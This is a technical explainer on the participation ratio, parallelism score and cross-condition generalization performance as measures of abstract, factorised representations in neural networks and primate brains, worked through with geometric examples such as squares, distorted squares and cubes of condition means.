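# The participation ratio and parallelism score as measures of abstract structure in neural networks

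## Abstract representations and how they are tested

Researchers compute the participation ratio and the parallelism score from a neural network's activity to describe how it encodes the properties of its inputs. A network that sorts pictures may encode shape in one consistent way and colour in another, so that whatever reads shape from red pictures also reads it from blue ones. Or it may use an unrelated pattern of activity for every combination of shape and colour. Both kinds of network can classify every familiar picture correctly, so accuracy on those pictures does not distinguish them. The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions the activity fills, and the parallelism score measures whether changing a variable shifts the activity in the same direction in every context.

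The approach came from neuroscience. *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) defined an abstract representation by a practical test and applied that test to both brain recordings and simulated networks.

### Hidden activity as geometry

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the previous layer, applies a fixed nonlinear function and outputs one number. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. For any given input, the state of a hidden layer is a list of numbers, one per unit, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. A layer of three units places each input at a point in three-dimensional space. A layer of 500 units places it in a 500-dimensional space, where distances and angles work the same way.

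*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of pictures that vary in shape (circle or triangle) and colour (red or blue). Shape and colour are latent variables, which are underlying properties of the input that the task depends on. Their combinations give four conditions, such as red circle. Pictures within a condition differ in other ways, such as size and position, so each condition occupies a small cloud of points. The centre of the cloud is the condition mean.

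To find out whether the layer encodes shape, a researcher fits a linear decoder, which has a weight for each unit and a threshold. The decoder outputs "triangle" when the weighted sum of the units' activity exceeds the threshold, so its boundary is flat, a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The restriction to flat boundaries matters because a flexible enough readout could memorise the label of every condition and would make almost any code look well organised, as Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) point out in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*.

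### Four arrangements of four conditions

Bernardi and colleagues draw four possible arrangements of four condition means in a space of three units. Their labels are different, but the pictures apply directly to shape and colour.

In the first arrangement, the points lie at random. Four such points form an irregular tetrahedron, and a plane can separate any two of its corners from the other two. A linear decoder can therefore read shape, colour, and the exclusive-or (XOR) grouping, which puts red circles with blue triangles and red triangles with blue circles. However, none of these decoders transfers to conditions it was not fitted on. For example, a decoder fitted to separate red circles from red triangles places a plane between those two clouds, and the blue clouds fall on either side of it by chance. The same problem arises in a layer with one unit for each conjunction of colour and shape,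 which Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, give as an example of a non-abstract code. A decoder fitted to the red pictures puts weight only on the two red units, which are silent for every blue picture, so it cannot distinguish blue circles from blue triangles.

The second arrangement has two clusters, one for both kinds of circle and one for both kinds of triangle. A shape decoder fitted to red pictures now works perfectly on blue ones, because a blue circle lands where a red circle does. However, the layer does not encode colour, so neither colour nor the XOR grouping can be decoded from it.

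In the third, the points are the corners of a square. Shape varies along one pair of sides and colour along the other, so decoders for both variables transfer. Every unit may respond to a mixture of shape and colour, since rotating the square doesn't change the accuracy of the best linear decoder. A linear decoder cannot separate the XOR grouping in this arrangement.

The fourth arrangement is a square distorted by pushing its corners out of the plane. All three groupings become decodable, and shape and colour still transfer if the distortion is moderate. For example, suppose red circle is at (0, 0, h), red triangle at (1, 0, −h), blue circle at (0, 1, −h) and blue triangle at (1, 1, h), where h measures the distortion. The shape decoder with its boundary halfway between the two red points subtracts 2h times the third coordinate from the first and compares the result with 1/2. Blue circles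 score 2h² and blue triangles 1 − 2h², so the decoder classifies both correctly when h is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, all four points are equally far apart, as in the one-unit-per-conjunction code, and transfer drops to chance. Above 1/2, the decoder misclassifies every blue picture.

These cases separate two words that much of the literature runs together. A variable is abstract when a linear decoder for it, trained in some conditions, works in conditions left out of the training. A representation is factorised when each variable adds its own fixed contribution:

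activity = baseline + contribution of shape + contribution of colour

Machine learning researchers call such codes disentangled, though stricter definitions exist. The interaction component is the part of the activity that depends on the combination of variables and so does not fit this sum. Clustering makes shape abstract but does not factorise shape and colour, because colour does not affect the activity. In the distorted square, both variables are abstract even though the interaction component h keeps the activity from fitting the sum.

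Factorisation also does not guarantee transfer. If the two blue corners of the flat square move 0.6 units along the shape direction, the code is still exactly factorised, but a decoder fitted to red pictures now labels blue circles as triangles. Uselis and colleagues consider a stricter requirement, that a linear readout trained in the standard way on any permitted subset of combinations should classify all combinations correctly, with the same probabilities whichever subset was used. They prove that any code meeting this requirement must be factorised, with contributions at right angles.

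### Cross-condition generalization performance

Bernardi and colleagues turn the definition of abstraction into a score called cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP). To compute it for shape, a researcher fits a linear decoder to samples from one circle condition and one triangle condition, then measures its accuracy on samples from the remaining two. CCGP is the average accuracy over all possible choices of training conditions.

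With four conditions, there are four ways to choose the training pair. On the square, training on the red pair gives perfect accuracy on the blue pair, and vice versa. The other two choices use diagonally opposite corners. A decoder trained to separate red circles from blue triangles, for example, has a boundary that passes through the two remaining corners, so it scores 1/2. The average is 0.75, the figure that Bernardi and colleagues give for a perfect square. The average is below 1 because there are so few points. With eight conditions at the corners of a cube, training on three conditions from each side and testing on the last pair gives 1 for every choice. Fascianelli and colleagues illustrate CCGP by training on red and testing on blue, which gives 1 on the same square, so CCGP values from different papers are comparable only if the training conditions were chosen in the same way.

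Ordinary held-out accuracy is measured on a random split of the samples, so every condition appears in both the training and the test set. The decoder therefore only has to handle variation within each cloud, and on the random arrangement it can reach 100 per cent accuracy while CCGP is at chance. Bernardi and colleagues found this gap in monkeys that had learned to hold or release a button for each of four images under two sets of rules that alternated without warning. Just after an image appeared, a decoder could read the current rule set from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90 per cent held-out accuracy, but CCGP for the same variable was at chance.

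Held-out accuracy is still useful as a ceiling for accuracy in the untrained region. Johnston and Fusi note that the two are equal in a perfectly abstract code, so the drop from the first to the second measures how far a code falls short. They also use a stricter test, in which a regression replaces the classifier and must predict the variable's value in the untrained region. This test reveals small distortions that don't change a classifier's answers.

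With few conditions, randomly placed clouds can give a high CCGP by chance. Bernardi and colleagues therefore compare each CCGP with the values they get after moving every cloud to a random location, and count a variable as abstract only when the difference is significant.

A score well below chance shows that the population encodes the variable, but with its axis reversed between the training and test conditions. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, simulated a population whose units respond only to the XOR of colour and shape. Red circles and blue triangles then share one location, and the other two conditions share another. A shape decoder fitted to red pictures therefore gets blue ones systematically backwards, and CCGP for shape and colour falls below chance, as it does in the distorted square once h exceeds 1/2.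 *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position and gaze* reports a reversed axis in measured data. A decoder trained to tell left from right for a participant's own position on a screen scored 0.73 on the position of the prey the participant had chosen to chase, and 0.32 on the position of the other prey.

Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) can reveal differences between animals that perform a task equally well. Fascianelli and colleagues studied two monkeys that followed a visually cued rule with equal accuracy. While the cue was on screen, one monkey's prefrontal cortex represented the cue's shape in an abstract format, and the other's represented the rule in an abstract format. The researchers then reanalysed the monkeys' behaviour and found matching differences in reaction times.

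However, CCGP tests a decoder that the researcher has added. The left-out conditions are new to that decoder but usually familiar to the animal or network, and Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that they assume novelty to the decoder is a good proxy for novelty to the animal or network. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) gives reason to doubt this for some networks. It describes networks that receive fully disentangled inputs and still fail on new combinations, because their later layers overwrite the factorised code with memorised training examples. High CCGP in one layer shows that the next layer could generalise by a simple linear readout, but whether it does has to be tested separately.

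### Shattering dimensionality and the exclusive-or

A code that supports transfer may limit what else a simple readout can learn. Bernardi and colleagues measure this loss with shattering dimensionality, the average held-out accuracy of linear decoders over all ways of splitting the conditions into two equal halves. Four conditions have three such splits, which are shape, colour and XOR. Eight conditions have 35, most of which don't correspond to any named variable. High shattering dimensionality means that a simple readout could learn almost any assignment of responses to conditions.

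A perfect square cannot reach the maximum because a linear decoder cannot read XOR from it. In a factorised code, the activities for red circle and blue triangle add up to the same total as those for red triangle and blue circle, since each total includes the contributions of red, blue, circle and triangle exactly once. The same equality holds for any weighted sum of unit activities. To decode XOR, the weighted sum would have to be above the decoder's threshold for both members of the first pair and below it for both members of the second, which would make the first total larger. No choice of weights can therefore decode XOR, however many units the layer has, unless the code also has an interaction component that breaks the equality.

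The table gives all three quantities for small, round clouds of equal size. CCGP is the average over all four training choices, with a score of 0.5 for any decoder that has nothing to separate.

| Arrangement | Held-out accuracy: shape, colour, XOR | CCGP: shape, colour, XOR | Shattering dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random points (typical) | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| Two clusters, by shape | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.67 |
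| Square | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.75, 0 | 0.83 |
| Distorted square, h below 1/2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0 | 1 |

The 0.25 for colour in the clustered code comes from the diagonal choices. A decoder fitted to distinguish red circles from blue triangles separates them by shape, so it gets the colour of every test picture wrong.

How well a distorted square can combine high CCGP with high shattering dimensionality depends on the noise. Bernardi and colleagues simulated a cube in a 100-dimensional space and displaced its corners in random directions. With little noise, a range of displacements gave values close to 1 for both measures. With five times as much noise, the two traded off smoothly, because a decoder needs a larger distortion to separate the XOR-like groupings, and a larger distortion impairs transfer. Learning can also shift a code along this trade-off. Wójcik and colleagues recorded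 from two macaques as they learned an XOR rule from scratch, and shattering dimensionality fell over the weeks of training. Colour and shape became harder to decode, while the XOR, the only grouping that predicted reward, remained as decodable as before.

### Why summarise the geometry as well

CCGP measures transfer directly, but it can miss changes in geometry, as the distorted square shows. Without noise, CCGP for shape stays constant as h grows from 0 to just under 1/2. Over the same range, the direction from circle to triangle in red pictures starts parallel to the corresponding direction in blue pictures and ends almost perpendicular to it, while the activity goes from filling two dimensions to filling three almost equally. The parallelism score detects the first change and the participation ratio detects the second, well before any decoder fails.

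A low CCGP is also hard to diagnose, because the coding directions may differ between contexts, the threshold may shift while the directions agree, or elongated noise may tilt the fitted boundary. The parallelism score measures only how well the directions agree. It needs only the condition means and no trained classifier, whereas a full CCGP analysis of eight conditions, with three training conditions from each side, requires 560 fits before any repeats. However, the score ignores the shape of the noise, which is a reason to report it alongside CCGP. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) reports both measures for eight conditions and all 35 groupings, and adds ordinary decoding accuracy to establish that a variable is linearly readable.

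Researchers must label the conditions before they can compute CCGP or the parallelism score, but for a model trained on ordinary text or photographs, there may be no agreed list of latent variables. Measures of effective dimension, such as the participation ratio, can be computed from activity without labels, as Yadav (2026) stresses in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*. However, they cannot identify which variables the dimensions represent.

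## The participation ratio, a count of the dimensions in use

The activity of a layer with 500 units could vary along 500 dimensions, but when units rise and fall together, it stays close to a line, a plane or some other low-dimensional part of that space. The participation ratio (PR) of such activity need not be a whole number, because a direction with little variance adds less than one full dimension.

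### From activity to a single number

The calculation starts from a matrix of activities with one row per input and one column per hidden unit. In *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, Ratzon and Barak (2025) subtract each column's average to centre the activities on zero, then compute the covariance matrix C. The entry of C for a pair of units is the average product of their centred activities, and the diagonal entries are the variances of single units.

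The eigenvalues of C, written λ, are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions called principal components. The first component lies along the cloud's longest axis, and each later one lies along the longest axis at right angles to those before it. The participation ratio is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ² = Tr(C)² / Tr(C²)

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Tr(C) is the total variance, and Tr(C²) is the sum of the squared entries of C, so a program can compute the PR without finding any eigenvalues.

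If k eigenvalues equal c and the rest are zero, the numerator is (kc)² and the denominator is kc², so the PR is k. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) points out that shrinking one of those k eigenvalues, without bringing it to zero, gives a value between k − 1 and k. The PR never exceeds the rank of C, the number of directions with any variance.

The PR can also be interpreted in terms of probability. Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives p, the share of the variance along that component, and the PR is 1/Σp². If someone picks a component at random twice, with each component's probability equal to its p, then Σp² is the chance of picking the same one both times. With k equal components, that chance is 1/k, so the PR is k.

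Multiplying all the activity by a constant a multiplies every eigenvalue by a², so the numerator and denominator of the PR both grow by a factor of a⁴, which cancels. Rotating the cloud turns the principal components but leaves the variances along them unchanged. The PR is therefore the same whether each unit responds to one variable or, after a rotation, to a mixture of several.

Rescaling the units separately can change the PR. Two uncorrelated units with variances 9 and 1 have a PR of 100/82, or about 1.22, and standardising each unit to a variance of 1 raises it to 2. If the same cloud is first rotated by 45 degrees, both units have a variance of 5, so standardising them scales the cloud equally in both directions and the PR stays at 1.22. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, therefore asks researchers to specify whether their eigenvalues come from the covariance matrix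 or the correlation matrix, which is the covariance matrix of standardised units.

Even when pairs of units are only weakly correlated, the population's activity can occupy far fewer dimensions than there are units. In *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026) rewrite the PR in terms of the entries of C. For N units with equal variances, whose pairwise correlations have mean zero and standard deviation s, their formula reduces to N / (1 + (N − 1)s²). With s = 0.1, a thousand units have a PR of about 91.

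### Origins in physics

The name comes from the study of vibrations, where the ratio measures how many atoms take part. Bell and Dean (1970), in *Atomic vibrations in vitreous silica*, computed how the atoms of a glass vibrate and found that the vibrations were mostly less spread out than the waves in a perfect crystal. Physicists measure this spread by adding up the atoms' squared displacements, squaring the total, and dividing by the number of atoms times the sum of the fourth powers of the displacements. The result is 1 if every atom moves equally and 1/N if only one of N atoms moves. *Phonon density of states of silica (SiO2) nanopore via molecular dynamics simulations* (2025) gives the formula as a useful measure for surface atoms, but its simulations use a variant based on each atom's share of the vibrations at a given energy.

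*Computational simulations of the vibrational properties of glasses* (2021) describes the ratio as the fraction of particles that participate in a vibration, and reports values around 2/3 for a crystal. The formula gives exactly 2/3 for a long standing wave, in which some atoms swing widely and others hardly move. In *New numerical approach to the Anderson localization problem* (1976), Weaire and Williams calculated the ratio to study how disorder in a material confines waves to a small region.

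This fraction of atoms becomes a number of dimensions if we replace each atom's squared displacement with the variance along a principal component and leave out the division by N. *Interactions between Intrinsic and Stimulus-Evoked Activity in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Abbott, Rajan and Sompolinsky, 2009) introduced this quantity as an "effective number of principal components" for simulated networks of 1,000 and 2,000 randomly connected neurons. Even with strong connections, the networks' chaotic activity filled only about 2 per cent of the available dimensions, and an outside input greatly reduced the number of dimensions in use. *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015) applied the same formula to neurons recorded in alert rats.

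### Condition means and single samples

Researchers compute the PR from a matrix whose rows are either condition means (one for red circles, one for blue circles and so on) or responses to individual pictures. The two choices can give very different results.

The PR of n condition means cannot exceed n − 1. Centring makes the means add up to zero, so each is determined by the others and together they span at most n − 1 directions. Four conditions therefore allow a PR of at most 3, and eight at most 7, even in a layer of thousands of units. The PR reaches this ceiling only when all the means are equally far apart. *Predictions enable top-down pattern separation in the macaque face-processing hierarchy*, which uses responses averaged over trials, notes that the number of stimuli constrains its estimates for this reason.

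The PR can be much higher over single samples than over condition means, because the covariance of single samples includes the variation within each condition as well as the differences between conditions. Suppose the four condition means of shape and colour form a square, and the size of the picture shifts the activity along a third direction with as much variance as shape or colour. The PR is then 2 over the condition means and 3 over the individual pictures. Random noise also adds to the single-sample covariance.

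Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making*, computed the PR from responses to individual images. They fitted 75 image-processing networks to the choices and reaction times of people playing a game. Players report which of four directions the central bird in a group is pointing. The PR over the four direction means could not have exceeded 3, but the PR over individual images could, because the images also varied in layout and position. A linear decoder could read the direction almost perfectly by the fourth layer, but the PR rose sharply in the fifth and sixth layers, then fell in the last. The single-sample PR can therefore change with little change in how well a decoder reads the task variable.

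### Worked values

The square of condition means has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Centring moves them to plus or minus 1/2 on each axis, so both eigenvalues are 1/4 and the PR is (1/2)² / (1/8) = 2. The four means in the one-unit-per-conjunction code form a regular tetrahedron. Three eigenvalues are equal and the fourth is zero, so the PR is 3 even though the layer has four active units.

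The distorted square, whose corners are pushed out of the plane by a distance h in alternating directions, has eigenvalues of 1/4, 1/4 and h². Its PR rises from 2 to 3 as h grows from 0 to 1/2, then falls as the out-of-plane variance exceeds the variance along each of the other two axes. The values in the table are computed from condition means without noise, and the eigenvalues are scaled to simple proportions.

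| Arrangement of condition means | Non-zero eigenvalues | PR |
|---|---|---|
| Two clusters, by shape | 1 | 1 |
| Rectangle, three times as long as it is wide | 9, 1 | 1.22 |
| Parallelogram with equal sides at 60 degrees | 3, 1 | 1.6 |
| Square | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Distorted square, h = 1/4 | 4, 4, 1 | 2.45 |
| Distorted square, h = 1/2 (regular tetrahedron) | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Distorted square, h = 1 | 1, 1, 4 | 2 |
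| Cube (eight conditions) | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Eight equally distant points | seven equal | 7 |

The rectangle encodes two variables perfectly, and decoders for both transfer as they do on the square. But its PR is only 1.22, because shape moves the activity three times as far as colour does. If shape moved it ten times as far, the PR would be 1.02. The parallelogram is also fully factorised, but the contributions of shape and colour are not perpendicular, so the variance along the two principal components is unequal. The PR of a factorised code of two-valued variables therefore cannot exceed the number of variables, and equals it only when their contributions are equally large and perpendicular.

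### Other ways of counting dimensions

A common alternative is to count how many principal components it takes to reach a chosen share of the variance. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) gives 80 per cent as a usual threshold. The rectangle has one dimension at this threshold and two at 95 per cent. The choice of threshold matters even more when the eigenvalues decrease gradually. If each is 0.9 times the one before, the count is 16 at 80 per cent, 29 at 95 per cent and 44 at 99 per cent.

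The PR of that spectrum is 19. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) uses the PR to avoid an arbitrary threshold, and *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) explains that the PR identifies the scale of the decay when a spectrum decays smoothly. In practice, the PR and threshold-based counts often rank datasets similarly. Dahmen and colleagues found that in recordings from the mouse visual cortex, the PR correlated well with the number of components needed to explain 70 per cent of the variance.

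The participation ratio is a poor guide to how many components to keep, although *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings* presents it as a principled way to choose. For the rectangle, rounding 1.22 to the nearest whole number would mean keeping one component and discarding colour.

Effective rank is more similar to the PR. It is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the variance shares, exp(−Σ p ln p), and it also gives k for k equal eigenvalues. Del Giudice shows that both belong to one family of entropy-based measures, in which the PR gives more weight to the large eigenvalues and so is usually lower. The effective rank of the rectangle is 1.38. For 30 personality scores from 617,180 people, Del Giudice obtained an effective rank of 17.47 and a PR of 10.78. Dividing the total variance by the largest eigenvalue, another measure in the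 family, gave 4.44. Because these formulas give such different results on the same data, dimension estimates are comparable only when they come from the same formula.

The name "participation ratio" can refer to different formulas. Ratzon and Barak also measure the dimension of weight matrices, using one version with squared singular values and another with unsquared ones. The singular values of a centred activity matrix are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues, so the unsquared version would give the rectangle a participation ratio of 16/10 = 1.6.

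All these measures are linear, meaning that they count straight directions in the space of activity. Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of continuous variables needed to specify a position on the curve or surface that the activity follows. A flat ring has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a single angle specifies any point on it, but its PR is 2. Jazayeri and Ostojic describe recordings from rodent neurons that track head direction. The activity followed a ring twisted like a rubber band, so it occupied many more linear dimensions than a flat ring does.

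The PR can exceed the number of underlying variables by any amount. For example, consider a curve with the 20 coordinates cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ and so on up to cos 10θ and sin 10θ. Over a full turn of θ, all the coordinates have the same variance and no two are correlated, so the PR is 20 even though the curve depends on a single angle. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) proves a general version for its class of network models, in which one latent variable can give a linear dimension that grows without bound as the network gains neurons. *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* (De and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows that two broad families of codes often observed in the brain also produce highly nonlinear shapes, which linear methods would miss completely.

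The PR can also fall below the intrinsic dimension. A flat sheet three times as long as it is wide has an intrinsic dimension of 2 but a PR of 1.22. *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (2020) calls the linear dimension an upper limit on the intrinsic dimension, which is true if the linear dimension counts every direction a surface occupies, but not if it is measured by the PR.

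A linear count is the more natural choice for studying abstraction, because abstraction is defined in terms of linear decoders. A decoder with a flat boundary may fail on a sharply curved path, even if the path depends on only one variable.

### Low dimension as a sign of abstraction

With K two-valued variables there are 2^K conditions. The means of a factorised code span at most K dimensions, one for each variable's contribution, while a code with an unrelated pattern for every condition can span up to 2^K − 1. These limits are 3 and 7 dimensions for three variables, and 10 and 1,023 for ten. Only the interaction component can supply the extra dimensions. If a network has learned a task with a few underlying variables, a low PR may suggest, but does not prove, that it has extracted those variables and not memorised their combinations.

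Sometimes that conclusion is right. *Predictive learning as a network mechanism for extracting low-dimensional latent space representations* describes a network trained to predict what an agent will observe as it moves. After training, the first three principal components encoded the agent's location, and the fourth and fifth encoded its orientation. Ratzon and Barak trained networks to predict the result of moving a given distance from a given state. When the training included longer moves, the PR of the last hidden layer fell and its activity collapsed onto an ordered line of states. In a version with images of digits, networks trained on larger steps had a lower PR and were more accurate on combinations left out of training.

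But a low PR doesn't imply a factorised code. The formula contains no task labels, so assigning the same points to different conditions leaves the PR unchanged. If the blue circle and the blue triangle swap corners on the square, the two circles end up diagonally opposite each other. No linear decoder can then separate circles from triangles, and the PR is still 2.

The distorted square shows that the PR can rank two codes in the wrong order. At h = 0.45 its PR is 2.97, close to its maximum, yet shape still transfers from red pictures to blue ones. At h = 1 the PR is back to 2, the same as for the perfect square, but transfer fails completely. The PR falls because the interaction component now concentrates two-thirds of the variance in a single direction.

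The PR also falls when a network discards a variable. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on eight inputs that combined three two-valued features, and computed the PR over the eight hidden-layer representations. Networks that had learned to sort the inputs by one feature had an average PR of 1.09, as their activity had collapsed almost entirely onto that feature. Those that had learned an XOR of two features had an average PR of 2.93. Networks with the hidden layer frozen at its random starting weights had a PR of 3.36, slightly above the PR of 3 for the inputs themselves, which form a cube.

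That loss can matter for later learning. In another experiment, Rubruck and colleagues trained 207 networks on a task where one feature gave the right answer for six inputs, and the other two features identified two exceptions. Networks with a higher PR at the end of training were more accurate on the exceptions, with a correlation of 0.70. In this task, a low PR went with missing part of the structure. A compact factorised code can also have a low PR, and distinguishing the two cases requires a measure that uses the labels, so Ratzon and Barak report both the PR and how well the first principal component predicts the latent state.

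## The parallelism score, a test of consistent coding directions

The parallelism score (PS) uses the condition labels to test whether changing a variable moves the activity in the same direction in every context. On the flat square, replacing a red circle with a red triangle moves the activity one unit to the right, and so does replacing a blue circle with a blue triangle. The two movements are parallel, so the PS for shape is 1.

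### From condition means to a score

To compute the PS for shape, a researcher averages the activity over all samples of each condition. Subtracting the mean for red circles from the mean for red triangles gives the coding vector for shape in red pictures, and the same subtraction for blue pictures gives a second coding vector. The researcher divides each vector by its length, so that only its direction counts, and takes the dot product of the two. The result is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

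With two variables there are only two contexts, so this one cosine is the PS. For k two-valued variables, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, compute one coding vector for each setting of the other k − 1 variables. That gives n = 2^(k−1) vectors, and the PS is the average cosine over all pairs of them:

PS = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over i < j

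Three variables give four coding vectors and six cosines. Ten variables give 512 vectors and 130,816 cosines, but a program can calculate the PS without computing each cosine. If L is the length of the sum of the n unit vectors, L² equals n plus twice the sum of the cosines, so PS = (L² − n) / (n(n − 1)). Since L² cannot be negative, the PS cannot fall below −1/(n − 1). This minimum is −1 for two vectors but only −1/3 for four, because four vectors cannot all point opposite one another.

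The parallelism score uses coding vectors in place of trained decoders. Bernardi and colleagues explain that if the noise is equally large in every direction, the weights of a linear classifier trained on two conditions point along the line between the conditions' means. Two parallel coding vectors therefore correspond to two decoders with parallel boundaries.

In the distorted square with distortion h, the coding vectors for shape are (1, 0, −2h) in red pictures and (1, 0, 2h) in blue ones. Their cosine is (1 − 4h²) / (1 + 4h²). The PS is 0.6 at h = 1/4 (an angle of 53 degrees), 0 at h = 1/2, and −0.6 at h = 1.

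Shifting, rotating or uniformly scaling all the activity leaves the PS unchanged, but rescaling the units separately can change both the PS and the participation ratio (PR). In the distorted square with h = 1/4, the third unit varies half as much as the other two. Standardising the units over the four condition means makes all three vary equally, which turns the figure into a regular tetrahedron and lowers the PS from 0.6 to 0. Bernardi and colleagues standardised the neurons in their monkey recordings but not the units in their simulated networks, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable.

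The PS is undefined when a variable has no effect on the activity. In the arrangement with one cluster for circles and one for triangles, the coding vectors for colour have zero length and therefore no direction. In real data, sampling noise gives them a small length and an arbitrary direction, so the PS can still be calculated. Researchers therefore need to check that a variable can be decoded before they interpret its PS.

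### Which conditions to pair

Shape has a natural pairing, because each condition on one side has a counterpart on the other that differs only in shape. Most of the 35 ways to split eight conditions into equal halves have no such pairing. Some named variables also lack one, such as the rule set in the task that Bernardi and colleagues gave their monkeys. Switching rule sets reversed the correct action for every image, so every coding vector for the rule set connects two conditions that also differ in image or action.

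Bernardi and colleagues avoid having to choose a pairing by trying every one-to-one pairing of the conditions on one side with those on the other. They compute the average cosine for each pairing and report the highest average. Four conditions allow two pairings and eight allow 24, but sixteen allow 40,320, each with 28 cosines to average. Zeng and Wang use the same 24 pairings in their study of language models. They subtract the means in the opposite order, which reverses every coding vector and so leaves the cosines unchanged.

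With this method, Bernardi and colleagues could compare all 35 groupings without favouring the ones they had names for. Just before an image appeared, the three highest scores in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex were for the rule set, reward and action of the previous trial. In the hippocampus, the two highest were for the rule set and reward, and the score for action was no higher than expected by chance.

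However, taking the highest score can hide a reversal. At h = 1 in the distorted square, the natural pairing gives shape a PS of −0.6. The other pairing matches the red circle with the blue triangle and the blue circle with the red triangle. Its coding vectors, (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), are perpendicular, so the reported score would be 0. A reader would conclude that the shape directions are unrelated, when they are largely opposite. Taking the maximum also raises the scores of unstructured activity, so a score from the best pairing needs a chance level that also uses the best pairing. The values below use natural pairs unless otherwise stated.

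### Variables with more than two values

*Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (Ito, Klinger and colleagues, 2022) extended the PS to variables with any number of values. Volunteers in the study followed instructions that combined three rules. The sensory rule specified which feature of the stimuli to attend to, the logic rule which test to apply to it, and the motor rule which finger to press with. Each rule had four versions, giving 64 combinations.

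The calculation takes two versions of a rule at a time. For the logic rules "both" and "either", there are 16 coding vectors, one for each combination of a sensory and a motor rule. The PS for this pair of versions is their average cosine:

PS = 1/120 × Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over i < j

The divisor is 120 because 16 vectors form 16 × 15 / 2 pairs. If the sum runs over all i ≠ j, each pair appears twice and the divisor must be 240. The formula printed in the paper sums over i ≠ j but divides by 16, which would give perfectly parallel vectors a score of 15.

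Four versions of a rule form six pairs, and the PS for the whole variable is the average of the six pairs' scores. In brain scans of the volunteers, Ito and colleagues found an average PS of 0.15 for sensory rules, 0.22 for logic rules and 0.29 for motor rules, counting only the regions where the score was statistically significant. The motor scores were concentrated in the areas that control movement.

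This extension does not require the values of a variable to lie along a line. The four logic rules could sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the PS would still be 1 if the tetrahedron had the same shape and orientation in every context. The final average can also hide differences between pairs of values. A score of 0.8 could come from six pairs at 0.8, or from five at 0.96 and one at 0. The second case might occur if two of the values had similar activity and the interaction component dominated the small difference between them.

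### Splitting the activity into components

The PS has a simple formula in terms of how much of the activity comes from shape alone and how much comes from its interaction with colour. Let s be +1 for triangles and −1 for circles, and let c be +1 for blue and −1 for red. Any four condition means can then be written exactly as

activity = m + s**a** + c**b** + sc**d**

Here m is the average of all four means, **a** is the contribution of shape, **b** is the contribution of colour and **d** is the interaction component. The product sc is +1 for blue triangles and red circles and −1 for the other two conditions, so **d** separates the two exclusive-or (XOR) groups. S, C and I are the squared lengths of **a**, **b** and **d**.

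To find the coding vector for shape, we subtract the activity for s = −1 from the activity for s = +1 while keeping c fixed. The terms m and c**b** cancel, which leaves 2(**a** − **d**) for red pictures and 2(**a** + **d**) for blue ones. The dot product of these two vectors is 4(S − I). If **a** and **d** are perpendicular, each vector has a squared length of 4(S + I), so

PS for shape = (S − I) / (S + I)

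In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) derive this formula and use it to work out how the PS changes during training. They describe S as the signal and I as the noise for shape. (In their notation, SC is the interaction, and I is the variation within a condition.) The formula also gives the interaction's share of the squared length of the coding vectors, I / (S + I) = (1 − PS) / 2. This share is 20 per cent when the PS is 0.6 and 5 per cent when it is 0.9.

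The corresponding formula for colour is (C − I) / (C + I), so the same interaction lowers the score more for a weakly coded variable. With S = 9, C = 1 and I = 1, the PS is 0.8 for shape but 0 for colour.

If **a** and **d** are not perpendicular, the numerator stays the same but the denominator becomes the square root of (S + I)² − 4(**a**·**d**)², which is smaller. The PS is therefore still positive whenever S exceeds I, but the simple formula gives a value too close to zero. If S exceeds I and **d** lies along **a**, the PS is 1 even though the interaction is not zero.

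A trapezoid has this geometry, for example with the red circle at (0, 0), the red triangle at (1, 0), the blue circle at (0.4, 0.5) and the blue triangle at (0.6, 0.5). Both coding vectors for shape point to the right, so the PS is 1, but the blue vector is a fifth as long. The simple formula would give 0.38. Bernardi and colleagues warn that a decoder trained on the widely spaced pair may do badly on the closely spaced one, because the same noise pushes many more of its samples across the boundary.

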